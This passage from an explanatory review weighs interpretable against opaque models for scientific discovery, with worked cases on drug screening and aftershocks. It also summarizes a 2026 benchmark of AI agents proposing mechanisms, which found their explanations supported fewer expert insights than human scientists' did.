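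These questions largely overlap with those about faithfulness and identifiability in a readable network. Answering all of them would still establish only how the model works. Hu and colleagues say that a claim about the world needs independent evidence, such as a new experiment. Researchers who read a mechanism from an opaque model therefore need the same test of correspondence as those who designed a readable one.

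### AI agents that propose mechanisms

An AI agent can run experiments, revise its hypotheses and write down a mechanism in words and code. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 26 partly solved problems from six sciences, such as why Antarctic ice shelves deform the way they do. Each agent had four hours, one powerful GPU and a simulator or similar environment for experiments. It had to submit an explanation, a program that makes predictions and a record of its work. Two AI judges decided which of 306 insights, chosen with experts in each field, followed from the submitted mechanisms.

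| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Problems on which the mechanism broke basic scientific constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two agents' mechanisms predicted almost as well as the human scientists' mechanisms but supported far fewer insights. When the judges could not run further experiments with the submitted mechanisms, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell to 22.7%. Experts who reviewed some of the work found that agents built on choices they had not justified and treated a good fit as an explanation. In one case, an agent suspected that a result was a numerical artifact but did not run the test that would have settled the question.

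The comparison favors the human scientists, who had no four-hour limit and whose published findings supplied some of the insights on the list. An agent got no credit for a valid insight missing from the list, but the expert reviews suggest that the AI judges were sometimes too generous. Agents are improving quickly, so these scores may soon be out of date. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the list of questions in advance improved its results considerably on the two problems where the researchers tried it, but scientists facing a new phenomenon have no such list.

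AI agents may take over some of the work of interpretable networks. If the mechanism is a short formula, an agent can propose it directly, without a network. An interpretable network is still useful when part of the mechanism is an unknown curve, such as how fast cells multiply at each density. It also fits a family of possible curves at once, so it depends less on the agent thinking of the right hypothesis. A researcher can then retrain it with new seeds or shuffled labels to check the result. The two could work well together, because an agent could write and test a custom design that would take a person months.

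### Two contrasting cases

Suppose a company wants to find molecules that kill a bacterium and can test 1,000 of its million candidates in the laboratory. If 100 of an opaque model's top 1,000 molecules work and 80 of a readable model's do, the company should use the opaque model. The laboratory test justifies each result, as Duede's argument requires, so nobody has to know why the model chose a molecule.

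The difference may be smaller in practice. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks in which readable models were only modestly less accurate than opaque ones. A readable model would also become more useful at the next stage, when chemists want to know which part of a molecule to change.

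Now suppose a seismologist wants to know which factors determine where aftershocks occur. The interpretation is the result here, and the seismologist cannot cause an earthquake to test it. The formula with distance and slip suits this purpose better than the network with 13,451 adjustable numbers because its inputs come more directly from measurements and its coefficients have small error margins. However, distance presumably stands in for physical processes that weaken farther from the rupture, so the seismologist can check the formula's pattern against new earthquakes but would need physical theory to explain the mechanism behind it.

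This case did not need an interpretable neural network either. A custom network is worth considering when simple models miss something important and the scientist knows enough about the process to design the network's parts. For the soil carbon model, for example, ecologists knew the equations for how carbon moves but not how the equations' parameters depend on the environment.

### Conditions for each choice

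| Condition | Favors an interpretable design | Favors an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The scientist wants to know how inputs relate to the outcome | Only the predictions matter, or the model only has to suggest candidates |
| Prior knowledge | The overall structure is known, but some parts are not | The full equation is known and can be fitted directly, or too little is known to design the parts |
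| Sample size | There are enough varied samples to separate the factors | Samples are few, which favors a simple statistical model, or there are millions of complex images or sequences, which favors an opaque network |
| Testing | Each test is expensive, so the scientist needs good reasons for choosing one | Tests are cheap enough to check many of an opaque model's suggestions |
| Cost of design | Many later studies will use the model | The question is a one-off, and standard software answers it well enough |

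The conditions can conflict. A medical researcher with data from 200 patients may badly want an interpretation but have too few samples to identify one. An interpretable network would then produce an interpretation without good evidence for it, so collecting better data would help more than changing the model.

The easiest way to start is to fit a standard additive model and an accurate opaque model to the same data. If they predict about equally well, the additive model is probably the better one to interpret, after checks for correlated inputs and stability. If the opaque model is clearly better, the additive one is missing something, such as an interaction. Scientists can use the size of the gap to estimate how much a custom network could gain before they spend months building it.
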